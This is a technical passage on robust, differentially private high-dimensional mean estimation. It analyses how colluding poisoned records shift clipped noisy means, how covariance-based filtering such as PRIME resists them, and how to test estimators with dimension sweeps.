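| d | Sampling error | Length of privacy noise | Shift from half-aligned records | Variance along v after the attack |
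|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.0002 | 0.11 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.0013 | 0.35 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.011 | 1.1 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 3.5 | 238 |

### In what sense each record is plausible

Suppose the adversary spreads v evenly over all coordinates, with entries of +0.1 or −0.1 in a random pattern of signs. Each measurement in a false record then has a mean of ±0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.71. Its average square is 1, the same as for an honest measurement. Extreme values are rarer in the false records, where about one measurement in 2,000 lies more than 3 units from zero, compared with one in 370 in the honest records. The attack moves each column average by only 0.035. This is large compared with the standard error of a column average, which is 0.001, but to notice the shift this way an analyst would need to know the true mean, which is the quantity being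 estimated.

Along v, however, the false records are extremely implausible. A standard normal variable exceeds 7.07 less than once in a trillion draws, and the largest of a million honest records would be only about 5. An analyst who knew v could remove every false record with a single threshold.

Without knowing v, checking records one at a time cannot identify the false ones. Every record is extreme in its own direction, so an honest record of length 10 has a component of 10 in that direction, just as a false one does. If v is uniformly random and the adversary draws each false record's length from the honest distribution instead of fixing it at 10, each false record on its own has exactly the standard normal distribution. A test that uses only that record, without v, can then do no better than guessing.

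Comparing records in pairs gives some evidence of collusion, because the angle between two honest records is about 90 degrees, give or take 6, while the angle between two colluding records is about 60. A colluding record is therefore plausible only when examined alone by someone who does not know the direction of the collusion.

### A fixed offset in 10,000 dimensions

The half-aligned records keep their ordinary length because the adversary shrinks the part of each record at right angles to v. In a simpler attack, the adversary draws records from the honest distribution and adds the same offset to each. In high dimensions, these shifted records can also pass a screen based on length.

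Let d = 10,000, with η and n as before, and let the offset be 10 units along v. The mean moves by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. If R = 102, the sampling error and the privacy noise each have length about 0.1, so the attack causes most of the error. If the offset is spread evenly over all the coordinates, it changes each measurement by only 0.1 standard deviations, which a batch of slightly miscalibrated instruments could also do.

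Write a false record as z + av, where z is an ordinary draw and a = 10. Its squared length is

‖z‖² + 2a⟨z, v⟩ + a².

The middle term averages zero, so the squared length rises by a² = 100 on average. The squared length of an honest record averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of √(2d) = 141, so this rise is well within ordinary variation. If the analyst discards the longest records, a cutoff that removes 5 percent of the honest ones also removes about 18 percent of the false ones. This reduces the shift only from 0.50 to about 0.44.

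The offset here equals d^(1/4), the scale at which one displaced record starts to become recognisable. *Efficient Robust Constrained Signal Detection via Kolmogorov Width Approximations* (2026) cites the underlying result, which Ingster and Suslina proved in 2003. Given a single normal vector with variance 1 in every direction, a test can reliably distinguish a zero mean from a nonzero mean of unknown direction only if the nonzero mean's length is at least of order d^(1/4). If the analyst knew the direction, an offset of a few units would be enough at any dimension.

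That result applies only to records whose random part keeps its full spread, so it does not limit the half-aligned attack. At d = 10,000, this attack places each record 70.7 units along v and moves the mean by 3.5.

### Excess variance gives the attack away

Both attacks leave a large trace in the data as a whole. Suppose the false records have an average displacement a along v. The shift is s = ηa. The variance of the whole dataset along v is

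(1 − η) · (honest variance) + η · (variance among the false records) + η(1 − η)a².

The last term comes from the distance between the two groups. For small η it is about ηa², or s²/η in terms of the shift. To double the shift with the same number of records, an adversary must quadruple this term. Giving the false records unequal displacements does not help, since that adds variance without moving their average. Diakonikolas and Kane build their account of efficient robust estimation on this relation between the shift and the variance.

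In the half-aligned attack, the false records all have the same component along v, so the middle term is zero. The variance along v becomes 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 50 = 3.3. With a million honest records in 100 dimensions, chance alone would raise the largest variance in any direction to only about 1.02. In the fixed-offset attack, the variance along v is 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 100 = 5.75, while chance alone would raise the largest variance to about 1.21.

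The analyst does not need to know v in advance. After either attack, v lies close to the direction of greatest variance, which is the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix and which a computer can find efficiently. But the clipped noisy mean never computes the covariance matrix, so an analyst who runs only that estimator receives no warning. Private filtering algorithms do look for this excess variance.

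The relation also works in reverse, as a certificate that the average is safe. Diakonikolas and Kane prove it for honest data that are stable, meaning that deleting any η fraction of the records leaves two quantities nearly unchanged in every direction. The average must stay within some δ_s of the true mean, and the variance within δ_s²/η of 1. (The subscript distinguishes this δ_s from the privacy parameter.) If the largest variance of the corrupted data in any direction is at most 1 + λ, then the average of the corrupted data is within

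O(δ_s + √(ηλ))

of the true mean.

The proof applies the variance formula in the direction that joins the average of the surviving honest records to the average of the false ones. Call the distance between these averages D. The variance among the false records cannot be negative, and stability keeps the honest variance from falling far below 1. This leaves

1 + λ ≥ (1 − η)(1 − δ_s²/η) + η(1 − η)D²,

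so D is at most of order δ_s/η + √(λ/η). The false records pull the overall average by ηD, which gives the stated bound. In the half-aligned attack λ is 2.3, and √(ηλ) = 0.34, close to the actual shift of 0.35.

### Attacks that leave the covariance nearly unchanged

An adversary who knows that the analyst will check the covariance must accept a smaller shift in the mean. The size of the reduction depends on what the analyst knows about the honest data.

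If the analyst knows only that the honest variance is at most 1 in every direction, the shift can be of order √η, the limit given earlier for bounded covariance. For example, if the honest variance along v is 0.5, the adversary can displace the colluding records by 3.2, which shifts the mean by 0.16.

If the honest data are normal with a known variance of 1, the adversary has no such room but can make some by deleting the 5 percent of honest records that lie lowest along v. These records average 2.06 units below the mean, so deleting them shifts it by 0.10. They also account for 22 percent of the variance along v. The adversary then adds 50,000 false records at 2.3 units above the mean along v, each with ordinary random components in all other directions. The variance along v returns to 1, no other entry of the covariance matrix changes, and the mean shifts by a total of 0.22.

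For smaller η, the tail of the normal distribution begins at about √(2 ln(1/η)), and swapping one tail for records on the other side moves the mean by about 2η times this distance, which is of order η√log(1/η). The same limit holds up to constants for any sub-Gaussian distribution, because deleting an η fraction of the records cannot shift the mean or reduce the variance much more than it does in the normal case. Diakonikolas and Kane give δ_s as order η√log(1/η) for sub-Gaussian data with identity covariance, given on the order of d/η² records, and as order √η for data with bounded covariance. If λ is no larger than δ_s²/η, the certificate then gives the two limits.

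At η = 0.05, constants obscure the difference between the limits, since √η is also 0.22. The difference is clear at η = 0.001, where the tail swap moves the mean by about 0.007 and √η is 0.03.

The benchmark of 0.087 omits a constant, and the tail swap can shift the mean by 0.22 without changing the covariance at all. At d = 100, the half-aligned attack therefore moves the mean only about 1.6 times as far as an attack that no covariance check can detect, and below about 40 dimensions it moves the mean less. The case against the clipped noisy mean depends on how the shift grows with d. At d = 10,000, the half-aligned attack moves the mean by 3.5, while the tail swap still moves it by 0.22.

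### Tighter clipping and simple medians do not remove √d

Clipping harder does not reduce the adversary's effect once the analyst corrects for the bias that clipping introduces. If R were 2 in the 100-dimensional example, the false records could move the clipped average by little more than 0.1. But a ball that small keeps little more than each record's direction, which biases the estimate towards the centre. If the true mean is a small distance t from the centre, the clipped honest records average only about tR/√d from it. To recover t, the analyst must multiply the clipped average by √d/R, which also increases the adversary's shift from ηR to η√d.

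Repeating the clipping step does not help either. If the analyst keeps moving the centre to the new clipped average and clipping again with a small radius, then, ignoring noise, the centre settles where the unit vectors pointing to the records sum to zero. This is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the records. Against the half-aligned attack it lies about 0.36 from the true mean, no better than the clipped mean. Diakonikolas and Kane give its worst-case error as order η√d, which arises when the false records all lie in the same direction.

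The coordinate-wise median does even worse here. The attack moves the median of each column by 0.043, which over 100 columns gives a distance of 0.43. Each column's error is only of order η, but the combined error over d columns is again larger by a factor of √d.

Clipping each measurement separately confines records to a box instead of a ball, which lets an adversary place them farther from the centre. With 100 measurements, each limited to between −5 and 5, the corners of the box lie 5√100 = 50 units from the centre. Liu and colleagues clip their data this way before filtering, and state that one record can then change by B√d, where B is the side of the box. Placing 5% of the records in one corner would move an unfiltered average by 2.5 units, although their lengths would make them easy to detect.

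Choosing the radius adaptively does not solve the problem either. The proven error bound for Ramsay's estimator, which recentres and regrows its ball several times, includes a contamination term of order √(dη). Ramsay expects the best achievable term to be √η and thinks the extra factor of √d is inherent to the method, which does not account for false points placed along a single direction inside the thin shell that holds most of the data.

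### Why one dimension is different

With a single measurement per record, the analyst can clip values to the range from −5 to 5 and alter fewer than one honest value in a million. If the adversary places 5 percent of the values at the upper edge, the mean moves by 0.25. If the adversary keeps them within 3 standard deviations to avoid notice, the mean moves by 0.15. Both shifts are of the same order as the worst shift of the ordinary median, about 0.13, which occurs when the adversary moves 5 percent of the values from one side of the median to the other.

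This protection comes from the narrow range, not from DP itself. If the analyst keeps the range but publishes the clipped mean without noise, the result is no longer private, yet the false records can still move it by only 0.25. If the analyst instead widens the range to ±1,000 and scales the noise to match, the result satisfies the same (ε, δ)-DP guarantee as before. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.011, so the result is still accurate on honest data. But if 5 percent of the records are false and set to 1,000, they move the mean by 50.

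The noise in a private mean grows with the width of the range, so an analyst already has a reason to choose a narrow one. In one dimension, good privacy practice therefore also tends to make the estimate fairly robust.

In 100 dimensions, the ball must have a radius above 10, although honest records rarely go beyond 4 or 5 units along any direction fixed in advance. A false record can lie most of the radius away from the center along one direction. To prevent this, the analyst would need to limit records to about 5 units along every direction at once, and a ball of that size does not do so.

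### When the privacy guarantee matches the attack

For one form of noise, the group-privacy bound and the attack agree on how the damage depends on dimension. In that respect the bound is not too crude, despite the mismatch between what DP covers and what the adversary controls.

This noise gives pure DP. Its density at a vector z is proportional to exp(−‖z‖/s), where s = Δ/ε and Δ is the sensitivity, here 2R/n. Changing one record moves the centre of the noise by at most Δ. By the triangle inequality, the distance from any possible output to the centre also changes by at most Δ, so the density at that output changes by a factor of at most e^(Δ/s) = e^ε. Moritz Hardt and Kunal Talwar introduced the general mechanism in *On the Geometry of Differential Privacy* (2009).

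The analyst draws the noise by choosing a uniformly random direction and sampling the length from a Gamma distribution with shape d and scale s. *Optimality of the Laplace Mechanism in Differential Privacy* (2015) gives this method and the average squared length, d(d + 1)s². In the 100-dimensional example, s is 0.000024 and the average length is ds = 0.0024, about twice that of the Gaussian noise.

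Joseph, Kulesza and Yu (2025), in *Approximate Differential Privacy of the ℓ₂ Mechanism*, give the exact distribution of the length, from which the chance of a large error follows:

P[‖Z‖ > α] = Γ(d, α/s)/Γ(d),

where Z is the noise and Γ(d, x) is the integral of t^(d−1)e^(−t) from x to infinity. For a target error α far above the average noise length, this probability falls roughly as e^(−α/s). Leaving sampling error aside, it is the estimator's failure probability β on honest data, so

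ln(1/β) ≈ α/s = αnε/(2R).

Group privacy covers about ln(1/β)/ε falsified records, the count behind the theorem of Georgiev and Hopkins. Dividing by ε and then by n gives the guaranteed fraction:

η ≈ α/(2R).

The largest shift in the attack calculation was 2ηR. Setting this equal to α gives the same fraction, η = α/(2R). The failure probability here is small enough for the guarantee to cover a fixed share of the data, but because R must exceed √d, that share is at most about α/(2√d).

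For α = 0.35 in the running example, the approximation gives 1.46 percent, and the exact Gamma distribution gives 1.40 percent, or about 14,000 records. On normal data, an adversary who places records at the boundary and deletes honest records on the far side needs about 24,000 records to move the clipped average by 0.35. The remaining gap, less than a factor of 2, exists because the guarantee also holds for datasets whose honest records are all at one edge.

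As long as α stays far above the noise length, ε cancels and the guaranteed fraction is α/(2R), so adding more noise does not raise it. Stronger privacy reduces each record's effect on the output probabilities, but the extra noise makes large errors on honest data more likely by a matching amount. Joseph and colleagues show how to use less of this noise when approximate DP is enough. In their comparison at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the mechanism with reduced noise has a lower mean squared error than Gaussian noise. This mechanism still satisfies pure DP with a larger ε, and repeating the calculation with that ε gives α/(2R) again.

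In one dimension, the same mechanism is the Laplace mechanism. With a range of ±5 and α = 0.35, the guaranteed fraction is about 3.5 percent.

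## Test a private estimator against colluding records

An analyst can work out on paper how far colluding records can move the clipped noisy mean. Most other private estimators choose their centre, radius or weights from the data over several rounds, so the analyst has to run them on poisoned data to find out. The analyst holds the corrupted fraction η fixed, raises the dimension d, and checks whether the error stays flat or grows like √d. The test data are synthetic, so the analyst knows the true mean and uses no privacy budget.

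### Run the dimension sweep

Sampling error also grows like √d, so a sweep over d that doesn't account for it makes every estimator look vulnerable. The shift from colluding records is of order η√d and the sampling error is √(d/n), so their ratio is about η√n regardless of d. With η = 0.05, the ratio is 50 for a million records but only 1.6 for a thousand, where the test can barely distinguish the shift from sampling error.

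1. Set η, ε and δ to the values planned for the real release, and choose n so that η√n is at least 20 or so.
2. Draw honest records from a normal distribution with identity covariance and mean μ. Keep μ away from the estimator's starting centre, since an estimator that fails and returns its starting point would otherwise get a perfect score.
3. Replace ηn of the records with a poisoned set. Choose its direction at random, because an estimator that clips each measurement separately may treat a coordinate axis differently from a diagonal.
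4. Measure the distance from μ to the estimate, and also to the plain average of the records as they were before poisoning.
5. Repeat with four times the dimension, for example at d = 25, 100, 400 and 1,600. An error that grows like √d doubles at each step.
6. At the largest d, repeat with four times the records. Sampling error halves and privacy noise falls to about a quarter, but a shift caused by false records stays where it was.

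*Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) compares non-private estimators while varying n, d and η. It uses the average in step 4 as its benchmark and treats matching it as a reasonable goal for a robust estimator. It also varies the true corrupted fraction while keeping the fraction the estimators assume fixed. That variation belongs in a private test too, since an analyst rarely knows η.

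Running a non-private robust estimator on the same data helps to locate the fault. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, 2017) refines polynomial-time methods that tolerate a constant fraction of corruption in any dimension, and tests them on synthetic and real data. If such a method's error stays flat on a poisoned set while the private estimator's error doubles at each step, the poisoning can be resisted and the private estimator lacks the defence.

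Privacy noise can also be mistaken for damage from the colluding records. In the clipped noisy mean, the length of the noise vector is proportional to R√d. The clipping radius R must also grow like √d, so the noise grows in proportion to d and quadruples at each step of the sweep.

Private estimators are randomized, so each setting needs many runs. If 50 runs produce no bad result, the analyst can be 95 percent confident only that the probability of a bad result is below about 6 percent. If 200 runs produce none, the limit is about 1.5 percent.

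### Choose the poisoned sets

Different sets of colluding records expose different weaknesses. The table gives the shift each set should cause in the noisy mean at η = 0.05, after clipping to a ball of radius √d + 2 around the true mean. An analyst can check the test code against these figures before testing a more complicated estimator.

| Poisoned set | d = 25 | d = 100 | d = 400 | d = 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
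| Distant outliers, all in one direction | 0.35 | 0.60 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Half-aligned records of ordinary length | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| Honest draws displaced by 3 units | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Half-aligned records split over five directions | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| For comparison, sampling error at n = 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

A test set of distant outliers might place them 1,000 units out. The clipped noisy mean fails on this set, but an estimator that deletes records outside the ball passes with no shift. Because such a simple cutoff is enough to pass, the set is mainly useful for checking whether extreme values disrupt the private choice of centre and radius.

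Length cutoffs don't protect against the half-aligned records constructed in the previous section. An estimator that deletes every record outside the ball shifts as far on them as one that clips. To keep its shift flat on this set, an estimator has to use how the records line up with one another. An analyst with time for only one sweep should run it on these records.

Colluding records displaced by 3 units shift even an undefended mean by 0.15 whatever the dimension, so an error that stays flat as the dimension grows is not evidence of robustness in this test. Small displacements are useful for finding corruption that a detector misses. Suppose an estimator accepts any dataset whose variance in every direction is at most 1 + λ. A displacement of about √(λ/η) then just escapes detection and shifts the mean by about √(ηλ). An analyst who doesn't know λ can try displacements from 1 to √d at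 each dimension and keep the largest error.

Even the best estimator will have some error. The tail swap in the previous section moves the mean by 0.22 at η = 0.05 without changing the covariance, so an estimator that relies on the covariance will be off by about that much. This error is acceptable as long as it does not grow with d.

Splitting the false records over several directions weakens the attack by the square root of the number of directions, but a defence that clears one direction per round can run out of rounds before it clears them all. With d = 400 and five groups, each holding 1 percent of the records, if the estimator clears three groups and stops, the remaining two still shift the mean by 0.20. Liu and colleagues note that false records may lie in on the order of d perpendicular directions, which would force such a filter to run about d times. Each round uses some of the privacy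 budget, so running more rounds requires more noise in each.

An error that grows with dimension on any of these sets is enough to reject an estimator for high-dimensional use. Flat errors on all of them are weaker evidence that the estimator is robust, because an adversary who knows the algorithm may find a set the analyst did not try, and only a proof can bound the error on every set.

### The experiments of Liu and colleagues

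Liu and colleagues ran this kind of sweep in the paper that introduced PRIME, a private estimator that looks for directions of excess variance and removes the records that cause it. They compared PRIME with a private mean estimator, published by Gautam Kamath and three colleagues in 2019, that has no defence against poisoning.

They drew honest records from N(0, I) and false ones from N(μ_bad, I), where every coordinate of μ_bad is 1.5. A false measurement of 1.5 is not unusual, since about 7 percent of honest ones are larger. But μ_bad is 1.5√d from the true mean, so the false records should shift an undefended mean by 1.5η√d. The last column below gives this shift, calculated from the settings.

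| What varies | η | ε | d | n | Expected shift of the undefended mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension | 0.05 | 20 | up to 100 | 1,000,000 | up to 0.75 |
| Dimension | 0.001 | 20 | up to 100 | 1,000,000 | up to 0.015 |
| ε, from 0.01 to 100 | 0.1 | varies | 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.47 |
| Sample size, from 100 to 10,000,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 50 | varies | 1.06 |

All four experiments used δ = 0.01. Liu and colleagues repeated each data point 50 times and plotted the standard error.

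With 5 percent corruption (η = 0.05), the undefended mean's error rose with the dimension while PRIME's stayed constant. The chart's error axis is labeled up to 0.7, which is consistent with the undefended mean's expected error of 0.75 at d = 100. PRIME's guaranteed error is of order η√log(1/η), or about 0.087 with the constant omitted.

With 0.1 percent corruption, both errors rose with the dimension. Because η√n is only 1, sampling error is nearly as large as the shift caused by the corrupted records. At d = 100, the sampling error of 0.01 and the shift of 0.015 combine to about 0.018, less than twice the error a perfect defence would leave. An analyst who saw only this panel might think PRIME also fails in high dimensions, but its rising error is ordinary sampling error.

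In the panel that varies ε, the undefended mean's error levels off at order η√d once ε is large enough, and PRIME's error levels off lower. PRIME needs a larger ε to level off, about 0.05 in this example. Below that, privacy noise dominates its error. The undefended mean levels off at a smaller ε because it uses its whole privacy budget to find the range of the data and average, while PRIME must divide its budget between those steps and the search for colluding records.

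The sample-size panel shows the same pattern. With few records, PRIME's noise makes it worse than the undefended mean, and with many records it is much better. Liu and colleagues recommend checking in advance which side of the threshold a dataset falls on. If there are too few records, the options are to collect more or to skip filtering and use the whole privacy budget on the ordinary private mean.

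When an algorithm declined to answer, they recorded the vector with 10 in every coordinate, the far corner of the region in which they assumed the mean to lie. At d = 50 this corner is 71 units from the true mean of zero, so one refusal in 50 runs would add 1.4 to the average error. Had they recorded the origin, a refusal would have counted as a perfect estimate.

The experiments are cheap to repeat. Each dimension took less than two minutes on a 2018 laptop.

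### How demanding those experiments were

The false records were easy to recognise by their length. A typical false record has length √(1.5²d + d), about 1.8 times that of an honest one at every dimension. At d = 100, false records have lengths of about 18 ± 0.9 and honest ones about 10 ± 0.7. A cutoff at 13.5 would remove almost every false record and about one honest record in a million. The analyst needs a reasonable centre to measure these lengths from, and the poisoned mean is good enough because it is only 0.75 from the true mean.

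So the experiments do not test the paper's strongest claim, that each corrupted record can look perfectly clean. A crude length check would also have kept the error flat as d grew. Half-aligned records would have tested the claim, moving the undefended mean by 0.35 at d = 100 instead of 0.75. That shift would still have grown like √d, so the conclusion about the undefended mean holds with a smaller constant.

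The false records were also easy for PRIME to detect. It stops filtering once the excess variance falls below a constant times η log(1/η). Liu and colleagues set that constant to 1, which gives a threshold of 0.15 at η = 0.05. In 100 dimensions, their false records raise the variance along the diagonal by 10.7, about 70 times the threshold. Half-aligned records would raise it by 2.3, still well above the threshold. A displacement of about 1.7 units would be harder to detect, because it leaves the excess just under 0.15 while shifting the mean by 0.087. The experiments tested displacements near that size only in the lowest dimensions, where 1.5√d is itself that small, so in higher dimensions the evidence that PRIME handles them is its theorem.

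Their adversary was also weaker than the one the theorem allows. The false records came from a fixed distribution that did not depend on the honest data, as in Huber's model. An adversary who reads the data can also choose which honest records to replace. In the previous section, that choice raised the shift caused by half-aligned records from 0.35 to 0.46.

A more serious doubt is whether the dimension sweeps reveal anything about private estimators, since their privacy guarantee is so weak. At ε = 20, changing one record can multiply the probability of an outcome by e²⁰, or about 485 million. With δ = 0.01 and a million records, even a procedure that prints 10,000 of them in full would satisfy the definition, though nobody would call such a release private.

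The attack would shift the undefended mean by the same 0.75 at ε = 1, because the shift comes from the average, not the noise. The noise itself would be larger, so weak privacy makes that estimator look better than it would in a real release. The panel that varies ε supports this account of the shift at d = 10, where the undefended mean's error never falls below order η√d, however large ε is.

Liu and colleagues say the threshold ε for the PRIME defence scales as d^1.5/(ηn), and they observed it near 0.05 when d was 10 and η was 0.1. If the constant of proportionality stays the same, raising d to 100 and lowering η to 0.05 multiplies the threshold by about 63, to about ε = 3. A sweep to 100 dimensions at ε = 1 would therefore have needed more than three million records, and about ten million at δ = 10⁻⁶, because the required sample size also grows with log(1/δ). This suggests that with a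 million records, PRIME's error would not have stayed flat up to d = 100 under the privacy settings an analyst would normally choose.

### A private estimator that resists outliers but not collusion

Ramsay's balloon mean, the estimator that recentres and regrows its clipping ball, is a useful second case. Ramsay designed it to withstand outliers, and it performs well in simulation, but it has a known weakness against colluding records.

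The algorithm assumes a known covariance and measures distances relative to it. With identity covariance these are ordinary Euclidean distances. It proceeds as follows:

1. Start from a guessed centre and a radius large enough to contain the true mean. The simulations used the origin and 50√d.
2. Run one round of the clipped noisy mean with this centre and radius.
3. Move the centre to the result, shrink the ball to a small minimum radius, and inflate it in steps of about 1 percent. At each step, count the records inside, add noise to the count, and stop when it exceeds a noisy version of τn, where τ is the share of records that the ball should hold.
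4. Clip and average again with the new ball. After a few rounds, publish the last average.

In 100 dimensions, inflating the ball from a radius of 1 to a radius of 10 takes about 230 counts. The algorithm uses a standard mechanism that reveals only where the counting stopped. Its privacy loss depends only weakly on the number of counts, whereas publishing every noisy count would cause a large loss. The whole algorithm satisfies zero-concentrated DP, with a parameter ρ equal to the sum of the values used in each round.

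An analyst who expects 30 percent contamination might set τ to 0.7 so that distant outliers cannot inflate the ball. The algorithm clips these outliers to the ball's boundary instead of deleting them, so they still count in the average.

### The theorem

Ramsay proves an error bound for elliptical distributions, whose density contours are ellipsoids, as long as their variance is finite. With high probability, up to constants and a smaller logarithmic term, the error is at most

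√(dη) + √(d log n/(nρ)),

where ρ is here the smallest budget that any round spends on averaging, capped at 1. Without corruption the first term disappears, and the bound matches the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. With corruption, no private estimator can be guaranteed an error below order √η over the same class of distributions, so the bound is too large by a factor of √d.

The extra factor comes from one step of the proof. Each false record can move the average by at most about R/n, so ηn of them can move it by about ηR. The squared length of an honest record averages d, so at most a fraction d/R² of honest records can be longer than R. A ball that leaves out a fraction proportional to η may therefore need a radius as large as √(d/η). With that radius, the false records can move the average by about η · √(d/η) = √(dη).

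This is the worst case for heavy-tailed data. Normal records all lie at a distance close to √d, so the ball stops there and the same step gives η√d. At d = 100 and η = 0.05, √(dη) is 2.2, η√d is 0.5 and √η is 0.22. The balloon mean does better on normal data than its theorem guarantees, but its error still grows with √d.

Ramsay points out that colluding records escape the method if they lie within the thin shell of typical lengths, and the effect of τ shows why. In 100 dimensions, a ball holding 90 percent of normally distributed records has a radius of 10.9, and one holding 50 percent has a radius of 10.0. Lowering τ from 90 to 50 percent therefore shrinks the ball by only 8 percent, and a half-aligned record of length 10 keeps practically all its influence. For a heavy-tailed t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same variance, the radii are about 13 and 6.5, so the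 same change in τ halves the pull of any record at the boundary.

The theorem does not apply at the sample sizes in Ramsay's simulations. Its formula for τ subtracts 16,384(d + 1)/n and other terms from 1, so even in two dimensions τ is negative unless n exceeds 49,000, and the largest simulated dataset has 5,000 records. Ramsay describes the constants as very conservative and recommends choosing τ by judgement. The simulations are therefore the only evidence about performance at those sizes.

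### The simulations

The main comparison covers dimensions of 2, 8, 16, 64 and 128, samples of 250 to 5,000 records, and privacy levels ρ of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, which correspond to an ε of about 0.75, 2.5 and 8.4 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Ramsay ran 200 trials for each combination on four kinds of data: normal, normal with contamination, heavy-tailed (the t distribution with three degrees of freedom), and banana-shaped. In the contaminated data, outliers with a shifted mean and an inflated covariance replaced 10 percent of the records.

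Two versions of the balloon mean took part. One held τ at 0.9, and the other lowered it from 0.7 to 0.5 over the rounds. The private rivals were:

- COINPRESS, which clips to a series of balls whose sizes follow a schedule fixed in advance;
- a private Huber estimator, which uses noisy gradient descent on a loss that gives large deviations less weight than squared error does;
- the instance-optimal mean, which sets a single clipping radius from a private quantile of the records' lengths.

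The version of the balloon mean with lower τ did best under contamination and heavy tails, and the two versions performed alike on clean normal data. The Huber estimator resisted contamination somewhat in low dimensions but did worse in higher ones. COINPRESS and the instance-optimal mean were reasonably stable, but less so than the balloon mean with lower τ.

In a separate sensitivity study, the starting centre, starting radius and step size made little difference. The error settled after three rounds in low dimensions and four in high ones. For an analyst with heavy-tailed data and no reason to suspect collusion, these results are a good argument for the method, since it needs little tuning.

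Tests that use outliers with inflated covariance are much less informative about poisoning, because the inflation pushes the outliers out of the shell where honest records lie. In 100 dimensions, doubling each variance gives the random part of a record a length of 14, about six standard deviations above the average honest length. Clipping then shortens the whole record, including the part that shifts the mean. Suppose the outliers have a shift of 10 units and four times the honest variance. Their length is about 22, so clipping them to a ball of radius 10 reduces the shift in each from 10 units to 4.5. At η = 0.1 they move the mean by 0.45. Half-aligned records, which clipping does not shorten, would move it by 0.71.

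The stability of COINPRESS also suggests that the contamination was mild. COINPRESS computes a sequence of clipped noisy means and has no defence against collusion, so half-aligned records should shift its estimate by an amount that grows like √d. Because it still does reasonably well on this poisoned set, the set is not a severe test of the other estimators.

Small sample sizes also limit Ramsay's comparison. At η = 0.1, η√n is 1.6 for the smallest datasets and 7 for the largest, compared with 50 in the main sweep of Liu and colleagues. In 128 dimensions with 250 records, sampling error alone is 0.72, about as large as the shift from a well-aligned attack. Ramsay also left out robust estimators that satisfy only approximate DP, because they offer weaker privacy, so the comparison does not include PRIME.

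A sweep with half-aligned records would fill the gap. With η = 0.1 and 100,000 records, the calculation for clipped means predicts that the balloon mean will shift by about 0.2 at d = 8, 0.4 at d = 32 and 0.8 at d = 128, regardless of τ. Ramsay proposes adding a private filtering step for such clusters.

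## Remove colluding records by private filtering

Colluding records can shift an average only by raising the variance along the direction they share. A filter finds the direction in which the data vary most, removes records that lie far out along it, and repeats until no direction has unusually high variance. Without privacy, this keeps the error at order η√log(1/η) in any dimension. Making the filter private is difficult because whether it removes a record depends on all the others.

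### One round of the filter

Liu and colleagues build on a non-private filter with four steps:

1. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the remaining records, and find the direction v of greatest variance.
2. Give each record x a score τ = ⟨v, x − mean⟩², its squared displacement along v.
3. Draw a random number Z, uniform between 0 and 1.
4. Among the 2ηn records with the highest scores, remove those that score at least Zτ_max, where τ_max is the highest score.

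The filter stops when the greatest variance falls below 1 + Cη log(1/η), for some constant C, and returns the mean of the remaining records. For sub-Gaussian data, on the order of d/η² records are enough to reach the error above with probability 0.9.

In a two-dimensional example with 20 records, two are false, so η = 0.1. The 18 honest records are centred on the origin, and both false ones lie at (3, 3). The false records shift the mean to (0.3, 0.3), an error of 0.42. The variance is 2.62 along the diagonal through (3, 3) and 1.00 at right angles to it, so v points along that diagonal.

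| Records | How many | Score |
|---|---|---|
| False: (3, 3) twice | 2 | 14.58 |
| Honest: (−1, −1) three times, (−2, 0), (0, −2) | 5 | 3.38 |
| Honest: (1, 1) three times, (2, 0), (0, 2) | 5 | 0.98 |
| Honest: (1, −1) and (−1, 1) three times each, (0, 0) twice | 8 | 0.18 |

In this round, the filter can remove only the four highest-scoring records, which are the two false records and two of the honest records that score 3.38. If Z = 0.6, the threshold is about 8.7 and the filter removes only the false records. The remaining records have mean zero and a variance of 1.11 in every direction. If Z = 0.1, the threshold is 1.46 and the filter removes all four, which leaves an error of about 0.2.

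### Why more false records go than honest ones

Because Z is uniform, the filter removes a record in the top group with probability τ/τ_max. On average, the number of honest records it removes is therefore proportional to their total score in that group, and the same holds for false records. In the small example, a round removes the two false records and an average of 0.46 honest ones.

The same happens in the earlier example, where 50,000 of a million records, each with 100 measurements, are false and half-aligned. Along v, each false record scores about 45, while the 50,000 highest-scoring honest records average about 6. One round removes practically all the false records and, on average, about 7,000 honest ones.

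The limit of 2ηn records matters when the attack is weaker. Most honest records have low scores, but there are so many of them that their total score could exceed that of the false records. Among the top 2ηn records, honest ones can contribute only about η log(1/η) to the variance. As long as the excess variance is well above that amount, false records must account for most of the group's total score. The filter stops when the excess variance is no longer well above it.

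Liu and colleagues show that the losses stay small over many rounds by counting the honest records removed so far plus the false records still present. This count starts at ηn, and its expected value never rises. By Markov's inequality, it ends at 10ηn or less with probability at least 0.9.

### Why noise on the filter's output is not enough

One record can cause an enormous change in the mean that a filter returns. The simplest way to make the filter private would be to add noise to that mean, but the noise would have to cover the largest such change.

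Suppose 1,001 records form two clusters along one direction, with 501 at +100 and 500 at −100. The mean is 0.1, so the records at −100 score slightly higher, 10,020 against 9,980. With η = 0.05, the first round can remove only the 101 highest-scoring records, all of which are at −100. That moves the mean further towards +100 and widens the gap in scores. After five rounds nothing remains at −100, and the filter returns about +100. If one record moves from +100 to −100, most records are then at −100, and the filter returns about −100.

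A single record has moved the result by 200. Clipping the data first would limit the change to the diameter of the ball, which is 24 for a radius of 12. For a million records, that is still a million times the sensitivity of the clipped average. DP has to hold for such data even though an analyst may never encounter them.

Dhar and Huang (2020), in *Designing Differentially Private Estimators in High Dimensions*, proposed this kind of noisy filter. They run an existing robust filter f and add Gaussian noise to its output. To bound the sensitivity, they go through the true mean μ:

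‖f(S) − f(S′)‖ ≤ ‖f(S) − μ‖ + ‖f(S′) − μ‖ ≤ 2b,

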